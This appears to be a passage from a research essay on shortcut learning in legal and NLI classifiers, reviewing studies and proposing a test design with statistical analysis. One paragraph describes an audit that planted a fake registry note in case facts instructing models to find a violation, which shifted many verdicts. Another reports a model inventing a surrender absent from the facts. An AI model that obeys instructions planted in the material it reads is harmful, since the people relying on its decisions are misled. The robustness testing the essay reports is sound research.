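In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on four tasks for which people had already written explanations. The tasks were to judge whether a claim is true (CREAK), whether one sentence entails another (e-SNLI), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE) and whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC).

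Each training set had 1,000 examples, which the researchers selected so that an irrelevant feature matched the label every time. The feature was the length of the text, the tense of its first verb, whether its first noun was plural, or which of two clusters a program had put the text in. One version of the model learned to give only the label, and the other learned to write the explanation and then the label. The 500 test examples had no planted link between feature and label. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four features, and how many percentage points each version lost compared with the same training on data without a planted link.

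| Task | Labels only, accuracy | Labels only, drop | Explanation first, accuracy | Explanation first, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 91.9 | 5.1 | 91.7 | 3.9 |
| CREAK | 69.1 | 15.1 | 79.1 | 6.0 |
| e-SNLI | 71.4 | 20.3 | 84.4 | 4.9 |
| SBIC | 67.9 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 4.7 |

Explanations reduced the drop on every task, and the average correlation between the model's answers and the cue fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Without a planted cue, the version with explanations was only 1.4 to 4.0 points less accurate on three tasks, and it was 0.8 points more accurate on CREAK.

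This result is better than the example of the police district and the violent robbery would suggest. The training data contained no exceptions to the cue, so the label loss gave the model no reason to prefer the right evidence, but the explanations probably did. To write that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather, a model has to use what the sentences say, because it can't get those words from their length. Once it has written the explanation, the label is easy to predict.

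The method failed on offensive posts when the cue was length. Accuracy was 50.4% with labels only and 53.4% with explanations, both close to guessing. This may be because these explanations come in two standard forms, one stating what the post implies and the other stating that it implies nothing offensive. The model could choose the form by the post's length and then give the matching label.

Small differences in these results mean little. With explanations, accuracy on offensive posts was 5.6 points higher after training with the plural-noun cue than after training without a cue, although a misleading cue shouldn't help. The paper also gives two accuracies, 76.0% and 85.8%, for what appears to be the same e-SNLI experiment with labels only.

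To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example the explanation of another example with the same label. Across CREAK and e-SNLI with three of the cues, these irrelevant explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.85 points over labels alone, compared with 10.25 for the real ones. So most of the benefit depended on the explanations fitting the text. In some of Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments with highlights, by contrast, random words produced nearly all of the gain.

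The correlations seem to contradict this, because on both tasks the average was lowest with the shuffled explanations. On CREAK it was 0.12, against 0.25 with the real ones, but the 0.12 includes a correlation of −0.43 for the cluster cue, which offsets two positive values. A strong negative correlation also indicates dependence on the cue, or the program may have numbered the clusters the other way round. Ignoring the signs gives averages of 0.40 for shuffled explanations and 0.25 for real ones, which is consistent with the accuracies.

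A language model can write most of the explanations. Given ten human examples and the correct labels, GPT-3 wrote explanations that raised scores over labels alone by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI. Human explanations raised them by 10.0 and 13.1.

Model size mattered more. On data without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for the smallest version of GPT-3 and by 1.75 points for the largest. On data with a cue, they raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the smallest and 6.9 points for the largest.

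Explanations also helped only when the cue was strong. On e-SNLI with the cluster cue, the correlation between cue and label had to be above about 0.8. The letterhead in the tribunal example, which predicts the outcome correctly 95% of the time, has a correlation of 0.90 with it. The word "represented" in the human rights data has a correlation of only about 0.5. If the same threshold applied to that data, training on explanations would not have helped against that word.

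*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) reports less encouraging results with naturally occurring cues. The study trained six smaller models, with 140 to 774 million weights, to give the label first and then the reasons, because earlier work had found this order more accurate. On sentence pairs, training with reasons made BART and GPT-2 models more robust when there was little training data. With more data, it tended to hurt performance on pairs where the usual cues mislead. Two versions of T5 did worse on HANS, the word-overlap test, when trained with reasons, at every training set size.

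The two projects may have reached different results because they order the label and reasons differently, but they also differ in model size and cue strength. In both, larger models benefit more.

### Reasons from a teacher that knows the verdict

Datasets of court decisions usually pair the facts with the outcome and contain few step-by-step reasons to train on. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, had a larger language model write the reasons. Their method, Juris Policy Optimization, trains small models to predict the article, charge and sentence in Chinese criminal cases:

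1. A teacher model with 72 billion weights reads a case and the court's judgment. It writes out four steps, covering the facts, the relevant articles, the charge and the sentence.
2. A smaller model learns to write these steps and the correct outcome from the facts alone, using 239,515 cases.
3. Reinforcement learning on another 9,691 cases has the smaller model write several answers to each case and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

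The score in the third step is:

reward = 0.75 × correctness of the outcome + 0.0625 × completeness of the four steps + 0.1875 × consistency between steps

Consistency has three parts: whether the charge fits the predicted articles, whether the sentence is typical for the charge, and how probable the predicted articles are given the facts, according to a simple word-based classifier trained on the same corpus. The third part could reinforce a shortcut. If theft cases happen to share an irrelevant phrase, the classifier will learn it, and the reward will then favour predicting the theft article whenever the phrase appears.

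In early experiments, the teacher started from the verdict and wrote a justification for it. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues changed the prompt to require the four steps in order, each building on the ones before. The teacher's input still includes the judgment, however, so the verdict can influence which facts it picks out. The same can happen in the Strasbourg court's facts section, which the court finalises after the judges have decided.

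### One decisive fact changed in 500 cases

To test whether the predictions depended on the legally decisive facts, the researchers' legal collaborators edited 500 test cases, changing one fact in each that should alter the outcome, such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the sum of money involved. A model passed if the article, charge or sentence it predicted changed in the direction the law requires. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion weights. The sentence score is 1 for an exact prediction and 0.61 for one that is off by a sixth.

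| Training | Sentence score on ordinary cases | Passed on edited cases |
|---|---|---|
| None on these cases | 0.211 | 43% |
| Forward reasons | 0.422 | 61% |
| Forward reasons, then reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 83% |
| Backward reasons, then reinforcement learning | 0.522 | 60% |

Between the last two rows, changing the teacher's prompt raised the sentence score by only 0.03 but the pass rate by 23 points, far more than chance would produce with 500 cases. A developer who looked only at ordinary cases would have had little basis for preferring the forward reasons. Similarly, the welfare-benefit networks had learned very different rules but scored about the same on ordinary cases.

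The test doesn't show that writing reasons helped, because it includes no model trained on outcomes alone. The model in the second row had also learned to write reasons. The researchers also don't report a control that edits an irrelevant fact. If a model's predicted sentences vary a little with any change in wording, they would sometimes move in the right direction by chance, which may account for part of the 43% in the first row.

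Kang and colleagues conclude that the prediction depends on the written steps. The 83% is good evidence that the prediction responds to decisive facts, but those facts also appear in the case description, so the model can use them without relying on its steps. Testing whether it relies on the steps would require changing the injury grade in them while leaving the case description unchanged.

Three legal experts, who didn't know which model had written what, also preferred the reasons written after reinforcement learning. They judged 77% of that model's charge steps satisfactory in 800 cases, compared with 59% after fine-tuning alone. These ratings measure how plausible the reasons are, and a plausible reason may not rest on the facts of the case. In one printed example, the model reduces a sentence because the defendant surrendered voluntarily. The step is fluent and legally correct, but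 the facts printed above it mention no surrender. Unless those facts were abridged, the surrender is invented.

### Authorities that models name but may not use

Lawyers expect a decision to follow from the authority it cites, such as an article, a precedent or a contract clause. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *CITED BUT NOT CONSULTED*, tested whether language models' verdicts do. They told seven models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on and then give a verdict. They changed the authority and left the facts alone:

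- In human rights cases, they asked whether the state had violated Article 8 (private and family life), then asked the same about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).
- In US Supreme Court opinions, they asked whether the case was about criminal procedure, then whether it was about economic activity.
- In confidentiality agreements, they asked whether the contract contained one obligation, then whether it contained another.
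- In excerpts from US decisions, the model had to choose which of five holdings a cited precedent stood for. The researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else.

The models named the authority in question in 67% to 100% of their answers, excluding the excerpts, where the name was part of the input. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer changed. "All" refers to samples of 30 cases. "Must change" refers to cases where the two questions have different correct answers. There were about 30 of these per model for human rights and the Supreme Court, and 10 to 12 for contracts.

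| Model | Human rights, all | Human rights, must change | Supreme Court, all | Supreme Court, must change | Contracts, all | Contracts, must change | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 48.1 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 51.9 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 21.4 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 21.7 |
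| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 43.3 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33.3 | – | 70.0 | – | 43.3 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.0 | – | 76.7 | – | – | – | – |

Sadhu and colleagues contrast the high rate of naming with the lower rate of changed verdicts. But the "all" columns are hard to interpret because the verdict often should stay the same, for example when a state has violated neither article. The correct answer changes in only 12 of the 30 contracts (40%), so the models changed their answers slightly too often. Qwen3-8B changed 13 answers, 8 on the 12 contracts where it should have and 5 on the 18 where it shouldn't have.

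The holdings column has the opposite problem, because the right answer stays the same when only the precedent's name changes. A model that can work out the holding from the surrounding text should therefore not change its answer. The researchers accept that the name may be redundant there.

A perfect model would score 100% in the "must change" columns, but ordinary mistakes would lower the score even of a model that uses the authority properly. If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, its answer changes in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Most of the contract results are close to 68%. Most of the human rights results are at about 50%, which is what a model would score by flipping a coin for each question. Llama-3-8B scored well below that, at 21.4%. It gave the same answer about both articles in nearly four cases out of five, which suggests that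 it based its verdict on the facts, regardless of which article the question was about.

Some of the human rights labels may cause a model's reasonable predictions to be scored as errors. If the court found a violation of one article and therefore did not examine a complaint under a second, the data would label the second article as not violated, even though the facts might support a violation.

Differences between the models are mostly too small to interpret with 30 cases each. For Llama-3.1-8B on human rights cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 76%. Model size made no consistent difference. The largest model was in the middle of the range on human rights cases and had the highest rate on Supreme Court opinions. Legal-Δ, which other researchers had trained for legal reasoning, was no more sensitive to the authority overall, though the audit used a reconstruction of it.

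In the human rights tests, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered between 14% and 23% of the verdicts, so part of the response to a new article may be sensitivity to wording. The researchers also added one irrelevant sentence to the facts, a fake registry note telling the model to find a violation. The five models tested then found a violation in 73% to 96% of cases. However, half of the sample were real violations, and the note changed the model's earlier verdict in 19% to 41% of cases.

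The audit also tried to estimate from the models' internal activity when each verdict was settled. It never found a human rights verdict settled before the model had named the article. But this result was almost inevitable, because the models' opening sentence repeats the question, which names the article. After the verdict had settled, the models named the article again in 20% to 70% of answers, though a model could use an article without repeating its name.

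### Changing the facts or changing the law

A legal decision applies a rule to facts. The test by Kang and colleagues changes a fact and keeps the law fixed, while most of the audit changes the legal question and keeps the facts fixed. A model can pass either test without reasoning well. If it bases the length of a prison sentence on the grade of the injury, it would respond correctly to an edited injury without using the article it cites. A model that always finds a violation of Article 8 and never of Article 3 would change its verdict whenever the question switched between those articles, without using the facts.

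So the 83% and the figures of around 50% don't conflict, and they don't show that Chinese criminal cases are easier or that reinforcement learning solves the problem found in the audit. The training also differed, since Kang and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of similar cases, while most of the audited models had no training for the task. Running both tests on the same models would be more informative than either figure.

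Neither project changed the written reasons. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment outside law that came closer to doing so. Researchers altered the intermediate structures that twelve models had produced before answering, and the final answers often stayed the same. The same thing happens in the dormitory example when the probability of robbery falls only to 0.93.

### Intermediate questions that the model answers only in training

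Written reasons can also be useful in training even if the model never writes any afterwards. *DAIS* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) splits a teacher's reasons into two to five short questions with answers. For a case under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, these might cover who is processing the data, for what purpose and under which obligation. A small model learns to answer each question given the earlier answers. It separately learns to give the final answer from the original text alone, which is all it does at test time.

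The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The first two tasks ask whether an action complies with the GDPR or the EU's AI Act. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and FOLIO contains logic problems.

| Training | GDPR | AI Act | MedQA | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 64.4 |
| Final answers only | 77.2 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 65.8 |
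| Written reasons, then answer | 76.2 | 53.3 | 80.4 | 66.4 |
| Questions without the earlier answers | 71.4 | 48.9 | 78.5 | 65.5 |
| Questions with the earlier answers | 79.9 | 58.9 | 81.5 | 68.4 |

Intermediate labels did not help by themselves. As the fourth row shows, models trained on the same questions without the links between them did worse on all four tasks than models trained on final answers alone. The links also had to be correct. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with mismatched ones, one model's accuracy on the AI Act fell from 48.6% to 40.0%, about the same as when it was trained on final answers only.

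Some of the smaller gains are uncertain. For one model on the AI Act, the paper reports both 63.8% and 65.8% with the full method, compared with 63.2% after training on final answers alone.

Wang and colleagues claim better accuracy and explicitly don't claim faithful reasoning. They are right not to, because the model doesn't compute its final answer from the intermediate ones, which is also true of a model with an auxiliary head. The test questions also come from the same collections as the training questions, so test accuracy wouldn't reveal a shortcut that works on both.

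### General models in place of trained classifiers

Developers could avoid part of the shortcut problem by not training a classifier, if general models that classify from an instruction were accurate enough. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested whether they are by replacing the classifiers in 24 published papers. The main replacement was Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option.

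Jev, given only a written question and each paper's label definitions, matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 where the published method was not trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it was. The only legal task was LegalSeg, which assigns each sentence in a judgment one of seven roles, such as facts or reasoning. Jev's macro-F1 was 52.0, compared with 77.0 for the trained method and 8.0 for an earlier prompted language model. The researchers chose many of the papers because they expected them to be hard, so Jev would probably succeed on a larger share of a random sample.

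Training on 500 labelled examples, with a further set for choosing between versions, closed much of the gap on 13 other tasks, none of them legal. Fine-tuning an encoder closed a median of 59% of the gap, and fine-tuning a language model with 27 billion weights closed 97%. Searching for better questions, without training Jev itself, closed 72%. This last method uses a small statistical model to combine Jev's answers to several questions into the final label, which makes it a kind of concept bottleneck. A developer can read the questions, but the exact probabilities can leak information, as soft concept values do.

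Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to annotation conventions that aren't clear from the label's name. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators labeled posts that promote supremacist groups as "incitement to violence". Writing such conventions into the question added only 2.5 points, while the full search for better questions added 14.4.

The rest of a trained classifier's advantage could come partly from shortcuts. A convention and a spurious correlation look alike in the labels because a model can learn either from examples but not from the definition. Both raise the score on a test set from the same source as the training data, and the comparison used each paper's own test set. The trained classifiers might lose some of their lead on texts where the shortcuts point to the wrong label.

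## Testing a remedy on 673 court cases

Law students have marked the legal issues and factors in 673 fair-trial cases, so these cases are well suited to testing whether intermediate labels lead a classifier to the right evidence. Mumford and colleagues used the students' labels to train factor classifiers but not a verdict classifier. The test proposed here would train a verdict classifier and check what its verdicts rely on. The results in the examples are invented.

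### What 135 test cases can show

The data contain 487 violations and 186 non-violations. If researchers hold back 20% for testing, they have about 135 cases, of which 37 are non-violations. The usual 95% margin for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

An accuracy of 80% on 135 cases has a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points. If the classifier recognises 70% of the 37 non-violations, the margin is about 15 points. Always answering "violation" would be right 72.4% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% is only just distinguishable from a rule that ignores the text.

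MCC scores that rule at zero, but the metric is just as unstable. A classifier that gets 82 of 98 violations and 26 of 37 non-violations right has an MCC of 52. If it gets four more non-violations wrong, its MCC falls to 43.

The formula also slightly overstates precision for small samples. In simulations with 100 test items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards 50% and never extends below 0% or above 100%. For 26 correct answers out of 37, the Wilson interval runs from 54% to 83%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for samples of 15 to 100. For samples below 100, Arawjo advises against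 bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the test items.

Comparing two classifiers on the same cases is more precise, because only the cases where they disagree matter. Arawjo recommends McNemar's test with a mid-p value for this comparison. The mid-p value is the probability that the disagreements would split at least as unevenly as they did if neither classifier were better, counting the observed split at half weight.

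Suppose two classifiers disagree on 27 of the 135 cases. If the one trained with intermediate labels is right in 19 of them and the other in 8, the mid-p value is 0.036. A split of 18 to 9 gives 0.087. The remedy would need a net gain of 11 cases, or 8 points of accuracy, for the p-value to fall below the usual 0.05. Even then, the Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for such differences, would run from 0.4 to 15.6 points.

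### Why 20 splits are not 20 tests

Mumford and colleagues repeated each experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Averaging over splits is sensible, but the results are not independent, because any two training sets share about 80% of their cases and each case appears in about four of the 20 test sets.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose a correction. Let *S*² be the variance of the results across *J* splits, with *n*₁ training cases and *n*₂ test cases in each:

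uncorrected variance of the average = (1/*J*) × *S*²

corrected variance of the average = (1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁) × *S*²

With 20 splits, 1/*J* is 0.05. The test set is a quarter the size of the training set, so the corrected factor is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. This is six times as large, so the standard error is about 2.4 (√6) times as large.

Suppose the remedy leads by an average of 6 MCC points, and the lead has a standard deviation of 8 points across the splits. The uncorrected standard error is 1.8 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. The corrected standard error is 4.4 points, which raises the p-value to about 0.19. Running 100 splits would hardly help, because the factor multiplying the variance would fall only from 0.30 to 0.26.

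The extra term is approximate because Nadeau and Bengio assume that a classifier's result on a case depends on the size of the training set but not on which cases are in it. The correction can therefore be too large or too small. They tested it on 500 samples of 300 examples each, drawn from a collection of letters of the alphabet. The uncorrected test found nonexistent differences far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%.

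The published results on the fair-trial data need the same caution. Mumford and colleagues report that leaf factors scored two points higher in MCC than intermediate factors, with a p-value of 0.0085. Their test assumes independent results, so the evidence for that lead is probably weaker than the p-value implies.

Five-fold cross-validation makes better use of the cases by testing every one. Researchers divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been tested once. With all 673 cases, the margin for an accuracy of 80% falls to 3.0 points, and the margin for recognising 70% of non-violations falls to 6.6. These margins still don't include the variation caused by which cases a network trained on. The proposed design therefore trains five networks with different random starting weights for each fold, takes their majority verdict,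 and repeats the whole procedure with a new division of the cases.

### Five ways to train the classifier

All the classifiers would use the same encoder and read only the facts section, without headings or paragraph numbers. They would differ in their training labels:

| Training | Labels used | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The verdict | Baseline |
| Auxiliary head | The verdict and the students' 23 issue and factor labels | Tests the labels where the verdict can bypass them |
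| Bottleneck | The same labels, with the verdict computed from the rounded predictions | Tests the labels where the verdict can't bypass them |
| Shuffled labels | The same labels, moved between cases with the same verdict | Tests whether the labels have to fit the text |
| More cases | The verdict, for thousands of extra cases | Tests whether the annotation effort was well spent |

The bottleneck requires labels for whether each relevant factor was satisfied, and these labels partly reveal the verdict. A classifier might improve just because 23 extra labels repeat the verdict in different forms.

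Shuffling the labels tests for this. If one violation involved a nine-year delay and another a missing interpreter, researchers would swap their complete sets of labels, so the network learns to predict a missing interpreter from the text about delay. Each factor stays as common as before, keeps its link to the verdict and occurs with the same other factors, but no longer matches the text. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) used a related method, shuffling input features among examples of the same class to test whether a classifier uses the connections between features. Shuffling the labels serves the same purpose as the random-word control for highlights.

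Shuffled labels can do harm, however. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation with an extra head trained on random labels. Labels shuffled once create a similar task, since a network can match them only by memorising individual cases. When the paper's random labels changed on every pass through the data, accuracy on them stayed at chance. Researchers should try both fixed and changing shuffled labels here, and require the true labels to beat whichever version performs better. The true labels must also beat verdict-only training, or their advantage might come entirely from harm done by the shuffled labels.

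The last comparison is between the time spent on annotation and the time needed to add more cases. The 27 students each annotated for four two-hour evenings, 216 hours in total, not counting an evening of training. Verdicts take almost no effort to obtain because the court publishes them. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) used a collection of 6,093 Article 6 cases with known verdicts. If checking a verdict and cleaning the text took five minutes per case, 216 hours would be enough to prepare about 2,600 cases.

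Two results give some reason to expect the extra cases to do well. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared edited sentence pairs with a similar number of ordinary new ones. The edited pairs helped, but no more than the ordinary ones. Steging and colleagues also found that more training data improved condition-by-condition scores on generated fair-trial cases.

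But the extra cases would mostly be old. Only 905 of the 6,093 date from 2015 or later, and the annotated cases probably include most of those. Among cases decided by an ordinary seven-judge Chamber, the court found a violation in 87.5% before 2015 and 69.8% afterwards, so the older cases would add relatively few non-violations. Steging, Renooij and Verheij's *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices* (2023), another experiment on Article 6, varied the training period from the previous 5 years to the previous 35 and found no clear effect on performance. A weak result from adding the extra cases would therefore partly reflect their age.

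### A planted cue, reversed at test

In the first test of reliance, the researchers would plant a cue by adding one sentence to the start of every facts section, either "The Registry filed this application in series A" or the same sentence with "series B". In training, 90% of violations would get series A and 90% of non-violations series B. That leaves about 54 exceptions among the 538 training cases in each fold, so using the facts could still improve the network's predictions of the training verdicts.

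At test time, each case would appear once with each sentence. The researchers would report accuracy when the sentence points to the wrong verdict. They would also report the share of cases in which swapping the sentence changes the classifier's verdict, which directly measures its reliance on the sentence.

This measure uses all 673 cases, so it can detect fairly small differences. Suppose that in 40 cases the swap changes the verdict under only one of the two kinds of training, 30 with verdict-only training and 10 with the auxiliary head. An exact test would give a p-value of about 0.002.

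The series sentence should affect true and shuffled labels differently. When labels are shuffled among cases with the same verdict, the text can help predict them only by indicating the verdict. The series sentence indicates the verdict well, so shuffled labels may strengthen the shortcut. True labels also distinguish a delay from a missing interpreter, and the network can't tell those apart from the series letter.

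### Pairs edited by lawyers

A classifier that ignores the planted sentence may still rely on another irrelevant cue, so the second test changes legally decisive facts. A lawyer would edit one such fact in each of 150 cases, for example whether the defendant had a lawyer at the first police interview. Half the edits would turn a violation into a non-violation, and half the reverse. Two other lawyers would decide each edited case independently, and the researchers would drop any pair of original and edited cases on which these lawyers disagreed. Each original would also get a version with an irrelevant change of similar length, such as a different occupation for the applicant.

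Some pairs will show no change in the verdict. Suppose a classifier changes its verdict in 10 pairs. If the changes had nothing to do with the law, each would be equally likely to go in the right or wrong direction, so a sign test applies. The probability that at least 9 of 10 go in the same direction is:

*p* = 2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.021

For at least 8 of 10, it is:

*p* = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.109

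A change in one pair is enough to change whether most researchers would report the result as significant. The same calculation can compare two kinds of training, by counting the pairs that a model gets right under only one of them.

A classifier should pass a pair only if it decides both versions correctly. *PROSE*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DAIS, uses 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that differ in one decisive condition. It tests Jeong and Lee's defence-lawyer prompts on pairs where a language model had found the defendant guilty both times. The prompts corrected 89% of the wrong verdicts but kept only 62% of the correct ones, and both verdicts were right in just 54% of pairs. Scoring only the innocent versions would therefore have made the method look much better than it was.

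The pairs must also stay out of the training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on such pairs and reached about 99% accuracy on new pairs. On cases from other collections, where the evidence was either sufficient or insufficient, accuracy was about 50%, and the models accepted the charge in 94% to 97% of the cases with insufficient evidence. The researchers think the models may have learned a shortcut specific to how the pairs were made. A language model had helped write those pairs, but a lawyer's edits could also leave traces. Lawyers should therefore lightly reword the originals too, so that both versions contain new writing.

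Sorting the pairs by legal issue would follow the welfare benefit tests, which examined each condition separately. With five issues, though, each would have about 30 pairs, enough to detect a large failure but too few to rank the methods.

### Later cases and unfamiliar states

Random folds let a classifier learn from cases decided after the ones it is tested on. Steging and colleagues trained four types of classifier on Article 6 cases, using either only earlier cases or the same number of cases from any other year. Three of the four did better with cases from any other year, although the gap was smaller for recent test years. The researchers recommend training on earlier cases and testing on later ones.

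For the fair-trial data, researchers could train on the earliest 538 cases and test on the latest 135. But this gives only one test set, with the wide margins calculated above, and training more networks doesn't add cases. Steging and Zbiegień had this problem with a test set of 34 Grand Chamber cases. They compared nine ways of handling uncertain training labels, and the average MCC ranged from about −6 to 23. For some methods, the standard deviation across seven training sets was close to 20 points. Results on 871 later Chamber cases were much steadier, but the classifier trained on the published verdicts had an MCC of only 14.

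A lower score on later cases can come from changes in the law or from a different mix of complaints. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the damages the court awards, separates its 2,897 latest judgments into 1,000 that resemble the training cases and 1,897 that are less like them. Dividing 135 cases this way would be useful for description, but the groups would be too small for a firm comparison.

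A separate run should put all cases against the same state in the same fold, so the classifier can't benefit from having learned how often the court rules against that state. Similar complaints, such as several about the same slow court, should also stay in one fold. Otherwise a network can recognise a test case from a near copy in the training data.

The margin of error also widens when cases are similar. Bowyer and colleagues found that error bars were too small when test items came in related groups and the calculation ignored this. Suppose the 135 cases came in groups of five and the results within each group had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the margin for an accuracy of 80% would grow from 6.7 to 9.0 points. To avoid this problem with the edited pairs, the lawyer should write only one pair per case and choose cases that aren't near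 copies of one another.

### Disagreement between annotators

The students agreed only moderately with each other, and errors in their labels would make the remedy look weaker than it is. *Annotated insights into legal reasoning* describes separate files for each of the 27 annotators, so researchers don't have to reduce the labels to a single answer. If three of four students marked a factor as satisfied, the network can learn to predict 75%.

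Researchers should then repeat the training with one randomly chosen student's labels for each case. If the benefit disappears, the remedy needs several annotators per case, which affects its cost. They could also check whether the benefit is larger in cases where the students agreed, although those cases may be easier in other ways.

Because the students labelled the court's reasoning, some labels may depend on information missing from the facts section. A lawyer could read the facts of 50 cases and mark which labels they support. If they support few of the labels, the remedy's failure would be weak evidence against intermediate labels in general.

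### Tuning and multiple comparisons

Developers have to choose λ, the weight on the intermediate labels, and when to stop training. If they choose using the test cases, luck inflates the score. If ten settings with independent errors all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of them would score about 85% on average on 135 test cases. In practice the errors will overlap, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still be as large as the effect under study.

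The researchers should therefore make these choices on part of the training data and try the same number of settings for each kind of training. Validation cases that contain the planted sentence would be unreliable for choosing λ, as with the planted punctuation in film reviews. One solution is to decide in advance to use the largest λ that lowers validation accuracy on the unaltered texts by no more than two points.

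The number of comparisons also needs a limit. If there were no real differences, 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. The proposed design therefore has one main measure, the share of edited pairs decided correctly, and one definition of success. The auxiliary head or the bottleneck must beat all three alternatives: verdict-only training, the better version of the shuffled labels, and the extra cases.

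Requiring all three wins doesn't increase the risk of a false positive, so the only correction needed is for trying two designs, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. A split of 9 to 1 would pass, with a p-value of 0.021. If any one win out of the six comparisons were enough to report, dividing 0.05 by six would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and 9 to 1 would fail. For larger sets of comparisons, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure or, with at least 30 items, the Romano–Wolf procedure. Both lose less statistical power than dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

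The definition of success also determines how many pairs the lawyers must write. Suppose the remedy is right in 80% of the pairs where it and a control differ. With 10 such pairs, it has a 38% chance of passing one of the three comparisons, and with 30 it has an 87% chance. If the two differ on a fifth of all pairs, the lawyers must write 150 pairs to get those 30. Computing is a small part of the work. Mumford and colleagues needed about five and a half minutes to train each of their networks, so most of the computing for this experiment would take a day or two.

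### Results for and against the remedy

The best result for intermediate labels would be for models trained with them to beat all three controls on the edited pairs and to change fewer verdicts when the series sentence changes. Irrelevant edits should have no more effect than before. The models should also do better than the controls on later cases and unfamiliar states, even if those tests are too small to confirm the difference. If only the bottleneck model beat the controls, that would suggest that the labels help only when the model has to base its verdict on them.

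If true and shuffled labels both beat verdict-only training by about the same amount, the benefit doesn't come from the labels' legal content. It could come from the extra training signal about the verdict, or from making the network harder to overfit. If true labels beat shuffled ones but not the extra cases, they teach the network something about the evidence, but a developer with 216 hours available would have no reason to collect them.

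If the remedy raises MCC without improving results on the edited pairs, that would count against it as a way to improve the evidence behind decisions, though it might still be useful for prediction. Resistance to the series sentence alone would be weak support for the remedy, because the classifier could still rely on other cues.

A result with no clear difference would be harder to interpret. If the remedy and a control differed on 30 of 150 pairs and each won 15 of those, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 points. That would be evidence against a large benefit over that control, but a gain of five points would still be possible, and detecting a gain that small would take several times as many pairs.
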